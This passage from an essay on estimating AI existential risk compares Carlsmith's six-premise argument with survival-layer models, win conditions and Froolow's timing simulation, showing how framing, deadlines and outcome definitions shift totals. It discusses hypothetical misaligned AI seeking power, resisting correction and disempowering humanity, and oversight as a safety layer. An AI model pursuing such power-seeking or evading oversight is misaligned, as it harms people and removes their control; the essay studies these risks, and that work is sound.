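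The stated totals don't answer this question, because a forecaster might believe that a direct estimate would have been five times higher and still report the product, as Garfinkel did. The 13 matching totals show only that those forecasters didn't adjust for any bias they suspected. Good Judgment could have collected a separate estimate by asking everyone for the probability of disempowerment by 2070 before they read Carlsmith's report. But the report might have changed some people's minds about AI, so it would also have helped to split the panel after they read it, asking half for only a direct estimate and the other half for the six premises.

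## Does it matter whether one lists steps to disaster or ways to survive?

Carlsmith's six premises are steps to disaster, all of which have to happen. Several of his critics prefer to start from survival. They can list requirements for survival, all of which must be met, or alternative ways to survive, any one of which is enough. Listing requirements tends to raise estimates of risk, while listing alternatives tends to lower them.

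Suppose a forecaster has little evidence about four questions on the future of AI and answers 50% to each. The overall estimate then depends on how the four answers are combined.

| How the four questions combine | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Disaster needs all four to go badly | 6.25% |
| Growiec and Prettner's mixture | 18.75% |
| Survival needs all four to go well | 93.75% |

In Growiec and Prettner's argument, transformative AI arrives and takes over, and disaster follows if its goals are bad from the start (12.5%) or if they go wrong later and it won't accept correction (another 6.25%). Surviving a takeover therefore requires two things to go right. Growiec and Prettner call answering 50% to every question "radical agnosticism", but the forecasters in the other two rows are just as agnostic. If all three sets of questions were about the same futures, a coherent forecaster couldn't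 answer 50% to every question.

### Soares's requirements for survival

Soares thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, has many requirements. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he worries that Carlsmith's total comes mostly from the choice to treat catastrophe as the outcome that requires several things to all be true. Carlsmith's positively worded versions don't address this worry, because they list alternatives, any one of which would be enough for survival. Someone who gives 50% to each of six alternatives gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, which is the same as a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe.

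To show what he has in mind, Soares lists three things that humanity needs in order to reach 2070 alive: at least 20 years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that is competent and takes alignment seriously. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. They multiply to 22.5%, so the chance of disaster is at least 77.5%. (Soares says that these aren't his own numbers.)

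Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that nearly everything depends on whether humanity really needs all three. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Let *b* be the chance of survival when at least one of the three is missing, and suppose for simplicity that humanity always survives when it has all three. Then

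P(survival) = 22.5% + (77.5% × *b*)

If *b* is zero, as Soares's wording implies, the probability of survival is 22.5%. It rises to 53.5% if *b* is 40%, and to about 95% if *b* is 93%. Carlsmith could therefore accept all three numbers in the example and still keep his 5% estimate for catastrophe, as long as he thought humanity would usually survive with something missing.

A year later, Soares (2022) published a much longer list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, with about fifteen conditions in three groups. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AGI safely, which includes a leading developer having enough time. Researchers have to solve the technical problem and notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation that reaches AGI first has to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones and keep its technology from leaking. Soares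 puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

If survival required fifteen independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, its probability would be only 3.5%. Soares recognizes that multiplying like this would be the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he doesn't do it. He grants that some conditions can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and that success at one is evidence of success at the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. He says his estimate of the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he adds. His pessimism therefore depends less on the length of the list than on the single judgement that humanity is unlikely to become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. His main example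 of incompetence is the American government's response to COVID-19.

In Alex Lintz's related model, *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, avoiding disaster also requires a sufficient combination of successes in technical research, cautious deployment and coordination between developers. Strength in one area can again offset weakness in another.

Soares's list of ways to survive omits the possibility that people stop a misaligned AGI after it is deployed. A commenter on the post, titotal, objected that Soares seemed to treat the AI's victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a very low bar, citing AlphaGo Zero, which needed about three days of self-play to surpass what humans had learned about Go in 2,500 years. This example is a reason to expect AI to become much better than humans at science,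 but winning a conflict also takes resources and physical access to the world, which Go doesn't test.

In his list, Soares takes Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 for granted. If Carlsmith did the same and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 5% to about 20%. Most of the gap between 5% and 90% must therefore come from other differences, including their disagreement about alignment and their different deadlines.

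### Lifland's win conditions

Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report. He wanted people to think about AI in terms of "win conditions", as good players of strategy board games often do. A win condition is a position from which a player would be confident of winning. The final goal would be a world in which aligned APS systems are in charge and there is almost no chance that anyone will ever create misaligned ones. An intermediate position might be one in which the major developers have agreed to slow down, less dangerous AI systems help police the rest, and researchers have time to work on alignment.

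He agreed that breaking down the route to catastrophe is technically fine, but thought that it biases people towards low estimates. When they picture a particular AI system or group of systems trying to take over, they easily forget how many developers there may be. Safety requires *all* of them to refrain from deploying a system that could disempower humanity. If *n* developers each have a probability *q* of deploying one, and their choices are independent, the probability that at least one does is

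1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 5%, this is 5% for one developer, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. Real developers copy one another's methods and obey some of the same laws, so their choices aren't independent and the true figure would probably rise more slowly. But this rough calculation still shows why a premise about "some" system might deserve a very high probability, even though people are reluctant to give one.

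Carlsmith's premises already refer to any APS systems that anyone deploys, so a coherent forecaster would have counted every developer. Lifland's point is plausible, but it is about what forecasters are likely to overlook, and he didn't publish an estimate that started from win conditions. His own 30% came from multiplying Carlsmith's premises, so it doesn't show how much the change of approach would matter.

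Carlsmith replied that the probability of reaching a nearly ideal future is too broad a question for his report. A forecaster would have to consider whether people will misuse aligned AI, whether the future might be mediocre without an obvious catastrophe, and whether something unrelated to AI might destroy humanity first. Suppose someone gives 55% to a win, 5% to a catastrophe from misaligned AI and 40% to everything else. The 45% chance of not winning is nine times the risk that Carlsmith wanted to estimate. The two approaches also differ because Carlsmith's estimate only runs to 2070. If nobody can build APS systems by then, he counts that as no catastrophe, but Lifland wouldn't count it as a win, because the danger would still lie ahead.

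Carlsmith and Lifland disagreed less than this suggests. Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower it, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. Asking only about stability keeps most of what is useful about win conditions and leaves out misuse and mediocre outcomes.

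### Four layers of safety

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists ways humanity could survive. It starts from a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two ways.

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
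- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

They picture these as slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if a hazard gets through every slice.

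Cappelen and colleagues argue that all four stories face problems. A technical plateau might not hold, because AI might help to improve AI, and even if it did hold, millions of human-level systems could be dangerous together. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but each country and company gains by defecting. For alignment, AI only has to be indifferent to humans, but indifferent systems could still compete with people for resources and resist human control. Developers would also have little use for AI that ignored people, so they would build something else. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, but it depends on fallible people, shutdown switches and monitoring tools.

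To estimate P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, they multiply the chances that each of four layers fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins and stopping at the first heads, which means humanity survives. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. The table shows their examples.

| Chance that the layer works if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
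|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working gets a P(doom) between about 32% and 81%. Moderate differences about each layer multiply into large differences in the total. The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the strong optimist's probability of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

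Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to justify a P(doom) below 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, getting P(doom) down to 5% requires alignment and oversight together to have at least a 75% chance of doing so when the plateaus fail. They regard that as quite a strong view. But a forecaster who gives alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, has already reached 75%. Since the same estimate can seem cautious when split into two steps, the fact that 75% sounds confident isn't much of an argument against it. Arguments about why each layer might fail are better, but they affect P(doom) only if they change someone's estimates for those layers.

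### What one failed layer reveals about the next

As with Carlsmith's premises, the layers can depend on one another, provided the forecaster updates properly on each earlier failure. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, in which case each layer has an 80% chance of working, or incompetent, in which case each has a 20% chance. Each layer then has a 50% chance overall, and treating the four layers as independent gives a P(doom) of 6.25%. Counting each failure as evidence of incompetence raises it to 20.6%.

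Failing to update gives too low a probability to the outcome that requires everything on the list to happen. That outcome is disaster here, but survival on a list like Soares's.

However, some failures might be evidence that a later layer will work. Cappelen and colleagues think AI accidents are one of the likelier ways for a ban to come about. They imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The ban fails in this story because oversight works well for a time. If bans fail for that reason in many futures, the lack of a ban should make a forecaster somewhat more optimistic about oversight, even though oversight eventually fails here.

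The layers may also depend on the same people and equipment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. It also warns that using one multiplication for every kind of AI disaster hides differences between them. Aligned goals protect people from a rogue system, for example, but not necessarily from a terrorist group whose instructions the system follows. A forecaster who gives the alignment layer a single number has to average over both cases.

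### Converting between premises and layers

Turning Carlsmith's "and" into an "or", a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, leaves a coherent total exactly where it was. With two premises that have probabilities *a* and *b*, where *b* assumes the first premise, the first is false with probability 1 − *a*, and the first is true and the second false with probability *a*(1 − *b*). These add up to

(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*) = 1 − *ab*

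which is 100% minus the product that the original list gives. The same works for six premises. The table turns each of Carlsmith's into a layer of safety, with his original numbers.

| Layer | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Share of all futures in which it is the first to work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems aren't feasible by 2070 | 35% | 35% |
| 2. There are no strong incentives to build them | 20% | 13% |
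| 3. Alignment isn't much harder than misalignment | 60% | 31.2% |
| 4. There is no high-impact power-seeking | 35% | 7.3% |
| 5. Power-seeking stops short of disempowerment | 60% | 8.1% |
| 6. Disempowerment isn't an existential catastrophe | 5% | 0.3% |
| None of them works | | 5.1% |

In this form, Carlsmith's argument is a Swiss cheese model with six slices. Cappelen and colleagues describe his calculation as similar in spirit to theirs, and note that negating any one of Dung's premises gives a survival story. Although they write about survival and Carlsmith writes about catastrophe, both arguments have the structure that Soares criticises, in which disaster needs everything to go wrong. Their moderate optimist's 6.25% is the 1 in 2ⁿ that Soares warned about, with four steps.

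Going the other way, the failure of each of their layers corresponds roughly to one or two of Carlsmith's premises.

| Carlsmith's premise | Layer that has to fail | Carlsmith | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | Technical plateau | 65% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Incentives | Cultural plateau | 80% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | Alignment | 40% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
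| 4 and 5. Power-seeking and disempowerment | Oversight | 26% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 6. Catastrophe | None | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Total | | 5.1% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The last premise gets 100% in their columns because their fourth failure already means that AI destroys humanity. Their numbers don't determine how to split the probability between premises 4 and 5, so the alignment fan's 60% could be 80% × 75% or 60% × 100%.

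The second row is the loosest match. Carlsmith's premise 2 is false if building APS systems isn't worth much to anyone, whereas a cultural plateau is a ban on something people badly want to build. In Carlsmith's breakdown, a ban would more naturally make premise 4 false, or premise 5 if it followed a disaster. Someone who gave a ban a 30% chance and used that figure as the chance that premise 2 is false would understate how strong they think the incentives are. The totals would still agree if the other conditional credences changed to compensate.

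The columns also estimate slightly different risks, because Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and don't count losing political control alone as destruction. Still, the conversion makes it easy to see where the estimates differ. Carlsmith and the moderate optimist have nearly the same total, but Carlsmith is much more confident that people could build dangerous systems and much more hopeful about what would happen next.

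### What does change

Listing ways to survive instead of steps to disaster can change which side people expect to give reasons. Cappelen and colleagues count this as an advantage of survival stories, because sceptics must then explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising arguments for disaster. The investor Marc Andreessen puts the burden on those who predict disaster. In the reasoning that Koçak and colleagues extracted from an interview with him, the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and therefore needs extraordinary proof.

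A forecaster who gives disaster 5% is also giving survival 95%, and both numbers need support. The burden of proof affects the estimate only if people treat unproved claims as false. Someone who did this would find none of Carlsmith's premises proved and conclude that there is almost no risk, then find none of the four survival stories proved and conclude that disaster is almost certain. Rules about who has to prove something do have a place in policy. A regulator can require a company to show that a drug is safe even if it probably is, because approving a dangerous one would do so much harm. But this requirement doesn't make the drug more likely to be dangerous.

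The choice of list also affects which scenarios come to mind. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the transition to AGI has gone very badly and then to look for scenarios that could have led there. Readers will come away with more ways to fail than ways to succeed. Greg Colbourn's *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (2023) instead asks people who put the risk from AGI at 1–10% to describe what happens in the other 90–99% of cases.

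The table of layers shows how Carlsmith's estimates divide the outcomes if APS systems become feasible by 2070. In 20% of cases, incentives to build them are weak. In another 48%, building aligned systems isn't much harder than building misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy. Nothing does high-impact damage by seeking power in 11%, and humans keep control after such damage in 12%. Nearly all the rest, about 8%, is catastrophe. A reader who found the 48% implausible would know which part of his report to read next. That figure is harder to notice when it appears as a 40% chance that alignment is hard.

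A list of survival scenarios could make survival seem either more or less likely. Support theory predicts that naming several ways to survive makes survival seem more likely. Cappelen and colleagues expect readers who examine the survival stories closely to find them as speculative as stories of destruction, which would make survival seem less likely. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving one group a list of steps to disaster and a similar group a list of ways to survive.

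The choice of list also determines how overlooked possibilities affect the estimate. Carlsmith's premises give too low a total if they miss a route to disaster, while survival layers give too high a total if they miss a way to survive, because every future the layers don't save counts as a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a layer for other survival stories. If it had a 10% chance of working, it would lower the moderate optimist's P(doom) from 6.25% to 5.6%. They already define alignment and oversight broadly enough to include some odd cases, such as rescue by God or aliens, and misaligned systems that keep one another in check.

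### Is either default justified?

Colbourn saw two main framings in debates about AGI, that doom is the default or that people are fine by default, and he holds the first view. In *P(doom|AGI) is high*, he puts the probability of doom given AGI at about 90% and assigns nearly all of the remaining 10% to exotic possibilities, such as our living in a simulation. He argues that alignment has several unsolved parts, that solving one would not solve the others, and that a superhuman AI would exploit any remaining flaw. He thinks AI developers should have to prove that their products are safe, and he complained in the comments that Carlsmith and others start by assuming that things will be fine.

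A reader replied that Colbourn was assuming the opposite. If any single failure leads to doom, each failure has to be enough *on its own*. Applied to Soares's three requirements, this means arguing that humanity would probably go extinct with less than 20 years to prepare, even if the technical problem were pretty easy and a competent research community were working on it. The reader thought that such arguments mostly start by assuming doom. Colbourn answered that there might be only two years left, and that nobody was close to solving any of the parts. Two years would be worse than twenty, but showing that a problem is unsolved doesn't show that leaving it partly unsolved is fatal. To show that it would be fatal, he relies on the claim about cracks, which is most convincing for an AI far more capable than humans and much less so for one that only outperforms them at some important tasks.

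Carlsmith's argument has a gap in the same place. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking by 2070 if at least one of his premises is false. The full risk is then

P(catastrophe) = 5.1% + (94.9% × *c*)

He thinks such scenarios add a percentage point or two, which makes *c* about 1% or 2%. If *c* were 20%, the risk would be 24%. But there are reasons to think *c* is low. In more than a third of the futures in question, nobody can build APS systems by 2070. In most of the others, alignment isn't much harder than misalignment or few people have reason to build the systems, so a catastrophe would need unusual carelessness or bad luck. No equally simple reason suggests that *b*, the chance that humanity survives without one of Soares's requirements, is close to zero. The requirements are matters of degree, and falling slightly short of one is very different from failing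 completely.

It is therefore easier to defend assuming safety in the futures Carlsmith leaves out than assuming doom in the futures Soares's example leaves out. This doesn't make 5% the right total. A pessimist can accept a low *c* but dispute premise 3, on the grounds that alignment is much harder than Carlsmith believes. The reader who criticised Colbourn also thought it unfair to demand a detailed technical argument for a risk below 10%, because nobody had given one for a risk above 10% either.

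## Are the breakdowns estimating the same event?

The breakdowns mostly estimate different events. Carlsmith's 5.1% is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens by 2070 in the way his six premises describe. Other authors choose a later deadline, count different outcomes, include causes he leaves out, or assume that powerful AI will exist. Any of these choices can change the total, even if two authors agree about AI and divide the argument in the same places.

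The table compares the main published totals. One is from Froolow, a modeller with a background in health economics, who rebuilt Carlsmith's argument around whether alignment or disaster comes first.

| Estimate | Total | Deadline | Outcome | Cause | Takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 2070 | Disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe | Misaligned power-seeking by APS systems | Nothing |
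| Lifland's broader estimate | 35–40% | Presumably 2070 | Any existential catastrophe | Anything in which AI plays a part | Nothing |
| Soares in 2022 | Above 90% | Our lifetimes | Ruin | AGI | Nothing |
| Cappelen and colleagues' examples | 0.01% to 65.6% | A few thousand years | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | Misaligned or misused AI | Nothing |
| The superforecasters' AGI question | 6% | 2200 | Extinction or drastically curtailed potential | Loss of control over AGI | AGI exists by 2070 |
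| Froolow's two models | 9.8% and 6.7% | None | Existential catastrophe | Loss of control over AGI | AGI exists by 2070 |

### Which outcomes count

In one hypothetical scenario, AI systems take over the world's governments against most people's wishes. They leave everyone comfortable and free to run their private lives, but keep all political power and use the resources of space for their own purposes.

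Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI systems rule but allow people a good deal of personal freedom. They call this loss of control, and count only loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, as destruction. Carlsmith would probably call the same future a catastrophe, since his replies on Open Philanthropy's reviewer form include futures in which nobody persecutes humans but they are "deprived of resources or opportunities to pursue their ends", especially on a cosmic scale. The definition of permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also covers this future, because it includes cases where people lose all influence over civilisation's direction but remain alive and prosperous.

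Suppose instead that a war with AI systems reduces humanity to a few million people for five thousand years, after which it recovers completely. Cappelen and colleagues would call that near-extinction and count it, but Carlsmith might exclude it because most of the long-term future would still be open.

Even people answering the same questions may have different outcomes in mind. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he wasn't sure what counted as disempowerment. He asked about a system that acts as a benign dictator, looking after people well but not letting them switch it off. Carlsmith was inclined not to count this if humans could still direct plenty of resources as they liked. Garfinkel also asked about a world run by software copies of human brains. Carlsmith thought the answer depended on whether the copies were human and on how deliberately people had handed over power. If the copies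 gained control through voluntary trades that most people would have rejected on reflection, he considered this outcome an edge case.

This ambiguity affects premise 5 more than the total. A reader who counts the benign dictator as disempowerment will give premise 5 a higher probability, but should then lower premise 6, because more of the disempowerments they have in mind turn out well. The two changes cancel unless the reader also changes what they count as an existential catastrophe. One person who works with such forecasts thinks extinction from AI is perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI in general. If that is right, a breakdown that includes only extinction could have a total a fifth as large as one that includes all extremely bad outcomes, without any disagreement about AI.

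### How much the deadline matters

A constant risk of about 0.11% a year would produce Carlsmith's 5.1% over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. Over a thousand years, the same yearly risk would give a total risk of 66%, which happens to be the figure Cappelen and colleagues' pessimist gives, so someone could hold both views.

The risk probably won't stay constant, however. If most of the danger comes in the first few decades after people build very capable AI, extending the deadline from 2100 to 5000 adds little risk, unless people might not build such AI until 2150, in which case the extension adds almost all of it. How much to adjust for a deadline therefore depends on beliefs about when AI will arrive and how long it will stay dangerous.

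Deadlines are also hard to apply to outcomes that have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against treating a failure to recover by some date as proof that recovery is impossible. If AI systems seized power in 2069, nobody in 2070 could check whether humans had lost it for good, so an estimate of permanent disempowerment by 2070 includes a judgement about the centuries after 2070.

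How much forecasters disagree can depend heavily on the deadline and outcome they are asked about. In 2023, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk spent eight weeks exchanging arguments and forecasts. Half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and half were experts worried about AI. At the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 20%. Only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years counted as a catastrophe, so a prosperous humanity under permanent AI rule wouldn't have qualified. The participants also gave the probability that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, meaning extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10. On this question, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median worried expert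 gave 40%.

The sceptics' median was about 250 times higher for the broader event. The worried experts' median only doubled, so the gap between the groups shrank from a factor of about 170 to 1.3. The deadline and the outcome changed together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. But they show that the same people, with the same beliefs, can produce totals almost as far apart as the published ones by answering different questions. No fixed multiplier can convert one kind of total into another, because sceptics would need a much larger one than worried experts.

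### What the premises leave out

Carlsmith's total is a lower bound because it covers only part of the risk. Let K be any existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking by 2070, and let S mean that all six of his premises are true. Then

P(K) = P(K and S) + P(K and not S)

S guarantees K because of the sixth premise, so the first term is the product of the six probabilities. The second term, the remainder, can't be negative.

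Several kinds of catastrophe belong in the remainder. Premise 3 requires dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy, but Carlsmith notes that someone might deploy an unattractive one by accident. Premise 4 requires a lot of damage, but in his replies to Garfinkel he describes AI systems that run their own economy, prosper and expand into space much faster than humans. Such systems could outgrow human institutions without damaging anything. Premise 5 could be false if a conflict with AI systems permanently ruined civilisation but left no AI in charge.

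The bound applies only to events that S guarantees. Carlsmith's 5.1% may include futures in which people lose political control but keep their autonomy, so it is not a lower bound on the probability of destruction in Cappelen and colleagues' sense, even though they allow thousands of extra years.

To show how large the remainder is, the next table compares the percentage point or two that Carlsmith adds with the gap between Lifland's product and his broader estimate.

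| | Product of premises | Remainder | Remainder as a share of the full total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 1 to 2 points | 16% to 28% |
| Lifland | 30% | 5 to 10 points | 14% to 25% |

The shares are nearly the same, but Carlsmith's remainder contains only power-seeking that doesn't quite fit his premises, while Lifland's also includes misuse. If Carlsmith had estimated Lifland's event, his remainder would have been larger by whatever probability he gives to misuse and similar causes. Neither remainder comes close to explaining why Lifland's product is six times Carlsmith's.

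*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, handles omissions another way, by making the remainder the second term of its breakdown. It gives no numerical estimates, but it carefully defines an existential outcome as at least one of extinction, the permanent loss of the capacity for a viable civilisation, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence. Avoiding one after a catastrophe therefore requires avoiding all three. The chances of avoiding each can't simply be multiplied, because the outcomes overlap and share causes.

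The second term also removes one way that a boundary can change the total. For the forecaster who allowed for quiet takeovers, lowering the damage threshold from $1 trillion to $100 billion raised the product of premises 4 and 5 from 26% to 27%. With a remainder term for takeovers below the threshold, the total is 28% both before the change (26% + 2%) and after it (27% + 1%).

### Froolow's race between alignment and catastrophe

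The only explicit date in Carlsmith's premises is 2070. Froolow thought this hid an important possibility, that researchers might solve alignment after people invent dangerous AI but before it causes a catastrophe. To find out how much this mattered, Froolow put the same survey answers into two models.

In 2022, Froolow surveyed 42 people in the AI risk community, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The questions covered steps much like Carlsmith's and when various events would happen. The simpler model based on their answers follows Carlsmith's chain of premises and gives a 9.8% probability that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming people invent AGI. The model with dates gives 6.7%, almost a third lower.

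The model with dates simulates which of three events would happen first. The first is a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, which requires Carlsmith's steps to occur. The second is a solution to alignment so complete that it ends the danger from out-of-control AI. The third is any other disaster, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or the deliberate misuse of AI. The simulation draws dates from the survey answers thousands of times, and counts a catastrophe from out-of-control AI only when it comes first. Froolow kept the probability of each step fixed at the survey average, so the difference between the models comes from their structure.

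The spread of the dates is what makes alignment matter. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. Anyone who looked only at the medians would conclude that alignment comes just too late. But when both dates are uncertain, alignment sometimes comes first. Here is a simplified version with invented dates, in which each of the nine combinations is equally likely:

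| | Alignment solved in 2050 | Alignment solved in 2060 | Alignment solved in 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe due in 2045 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe due in 2055 | Prevented | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe due in 2065 | Prevented | Prevented | Catastrophe |

The median dates are 2055 and 2060, yet alignment prevents a third of the catastrophes. Reducing 9.8% by a third would leave 6.5%, which is close to Froolow's result.

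This depends on the two dates varying independently. Suppose instead that fast AI progress brings both forward and slow progress delays both, so that catastrophe in 2045 always goes with alignment in 2050, 2055 with 2060, and 2065 with 2070. Alignment then always arrives five years too late and prevents nothing. Froolow's description suggests that the simulation draws each date separately, which would ignore any such link in the respondents' answers. Only about 20% of respondents put alignment before catastrophe, so if the simulation used each respondent's own pair of dates, alignment would prevent roughly a fifth of the catastrophes.

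Some of the 3.1-point drop is unrelated to alignment. Froolow notes that quite a lot of it is probability that moved to the other disasters. If a nuclear war destroys civilisation first, an AI system can no longer do so, which lowers the estimate of AI risk without making people safer. Cappelen and colleagues mention a similar adjustment, subtracting the chance that something else destroys humanity, but leave readers to make it.

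The survey has several weaknesses, most of which Froolow points out:

- Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways.
- Some assumed that no other existential catastrophe would happen first and others didn't, so the model may subtract the other disasters twice for some people.
- The questions didn't require AI to arrive by 2070. Seven people expected it later, so Froolow had to cap the dates.
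- Froolow took a missing date for alignment to mean that the person thought it impossible.
- People couldn't give a range of dates, so the spread in the model reflects disagreement between respondents more than each person's own uncertainty.

Froolow left the probabilities unchanged but added three assumptions about the world: that a single breakthrough can make AI permanently safe, that it can come at any time before disaster strikes, and that its date has the distribution found in the survey. Someone could accept all of Carlsmith's premises and still reject any of these. Moving the boundaries between premises can't by itself lower a coherent forecaster's total. The drop from 9.8% to 6.7% comes from the added assumptions, so it isn't evidence that boundaries affect totals.

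The new assumption might still improve the estimate if the respondents had forgotten that researchers could solve alignment in time. But they may already have allowed for this when they estimated how likely it is that alignment will be hard, or that a misaligned system will do serious harm. The model would then count the same possibility twice. Froolow tries to prevent this by separating alignment that needs no effort from alignment that is difficult but achievable. Since respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant, their answers probably don't follow that distinction. One check would be to show them both models and ask which total they accept.

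In an exploratory version, Froolow let humanity win by inventing a reliable test for misalignment before using AI in high-risk settings, which lowered the estimated risk further. Another modeller could raise the estimate by adding the possibility that alignment methods stop working on more capable systems. Froolow doesn't think the model with dates is simply better than Carlsmith's, and worries that its specific predictions about timing could make it "simple, compelling and wrong".

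### Replacing the chain with a network

Besides a race, another alternative to a chain of premises is a network, in which arrows connect each claim to the claims that directly affect it. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) started to map claims about AI progress, alignment and takeover this way, but Froolow considered the project incomplete and believed it had ended.

In a network, a claim can affect several others, and several routes can lead to the same catastrophe. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that developers are careful. If they are, there is a 20% chance that alignment fails and, separately, a 10% chance that nobody would be able to stop misaligned systems. If they are careless, those chances are 60% and 70%. The probability that both things go wrong is

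(50% × 20% × 10%) + (50% × 60% × 70%) = 22%

A chain also gives 22% if alignment fails in 40% of all cases and nobody can stop the systems in 55% of those. But the 55% is hard to guess directly, because it depends partly on what a failure of alignment reveals about the developers. The network has a separate estimate of how careful they are. It can also include misuse by adding an arrow, whereas Carlsmith would have to put misuse in a remainder.

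The drawback of a network is that it can need many more estimates than a chain. A chain of six premises needs six probabilities, because only the case where all six are true matters. A network of six yes-or-no claims that all affect one another can need 63. Few people could estimate that many values carefully, and guessing most of them may not produce a better overall estimate.

### Putting two totals on a common event

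Before comparing two totals, one can convert both to an event that lies as close as possible to each of the originals. For each author,

P(common event) = P(author's event) × *s* + *r*

where *s* is the share of the author's event that also belongs to the common event, and *r* is the probability of any part of the common event that the author's event leaves out.

Carlsmith's estimate is 5.1%. Cappelen and colleagues' "alignment fan", who is hopeful about alignment but expects few technical barriers to powerful AI, reaches 21.6%, which looks more than four times as pessimistic. A suitable common event for comparing them is that misaligned, power-seeking AI destroys humanity by 2070, with "destroys" in Cappelen and colleagues' sense.

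| Step | Carlsmith | Alignment fan | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the published total | 5.1% | 21.6% | Published |
| Add power-seeking that doesn't fit the six premises | Add 1.5 points: 6.6% | Already included | Midpoint of Carlsmith's "percentage point or two" |
| Remove takeovers that leave people their autonomy | Keep 90%: 5.9% | Already excluded | **Assumption** |
| Add near-extinctions that Carlsmith wouldn't call existential | Add nothing: 5.9% | Already included | **Assumption** |
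| Remove destruction after 2070 | Already excluded | Keep 50%: 10.8% | **Assumption** |
| Remove misuse and other causes | Already excluded | Keep 80%: 8.6% | **Assumption** |

The adjusted totals are 5.9% and 8.6%, so the gap shrinks from a factor of 4.2 to a factor of 1.5. Most of the original difference arose because the breakdowns were estimating different events.

That conclusion depends on the four assumptions, especially the share of the fan's risk that comes before 2070. Carlsmith's 65% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070 can be combined with the fan's 90% chance that technical barriers never stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Perhaps 72% (65/90) of the fan's dangerous futures then involve dangerous AI by 2070. If 70% of the catastrophes in those futures also happen by then, the share is about 50%. But 70% is a guess, and "extremely powerful" probably requires more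 than being an APS system, which would lower the share.

If the share were 90%, the fan's adjusted total would be 15.6%, still well above Carlsmith's. If it were below about 34%, the fan's total would be the lower of the two. The comparison also changes if we use Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10%. That estimate already covers all power-seeking catastrophes by 2070, so it needs no addition for those outside his premises. Keeping 90% of it gives more than 9%, slightly above the fan's 8.6%.

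## How far apart are people who use the same premises?

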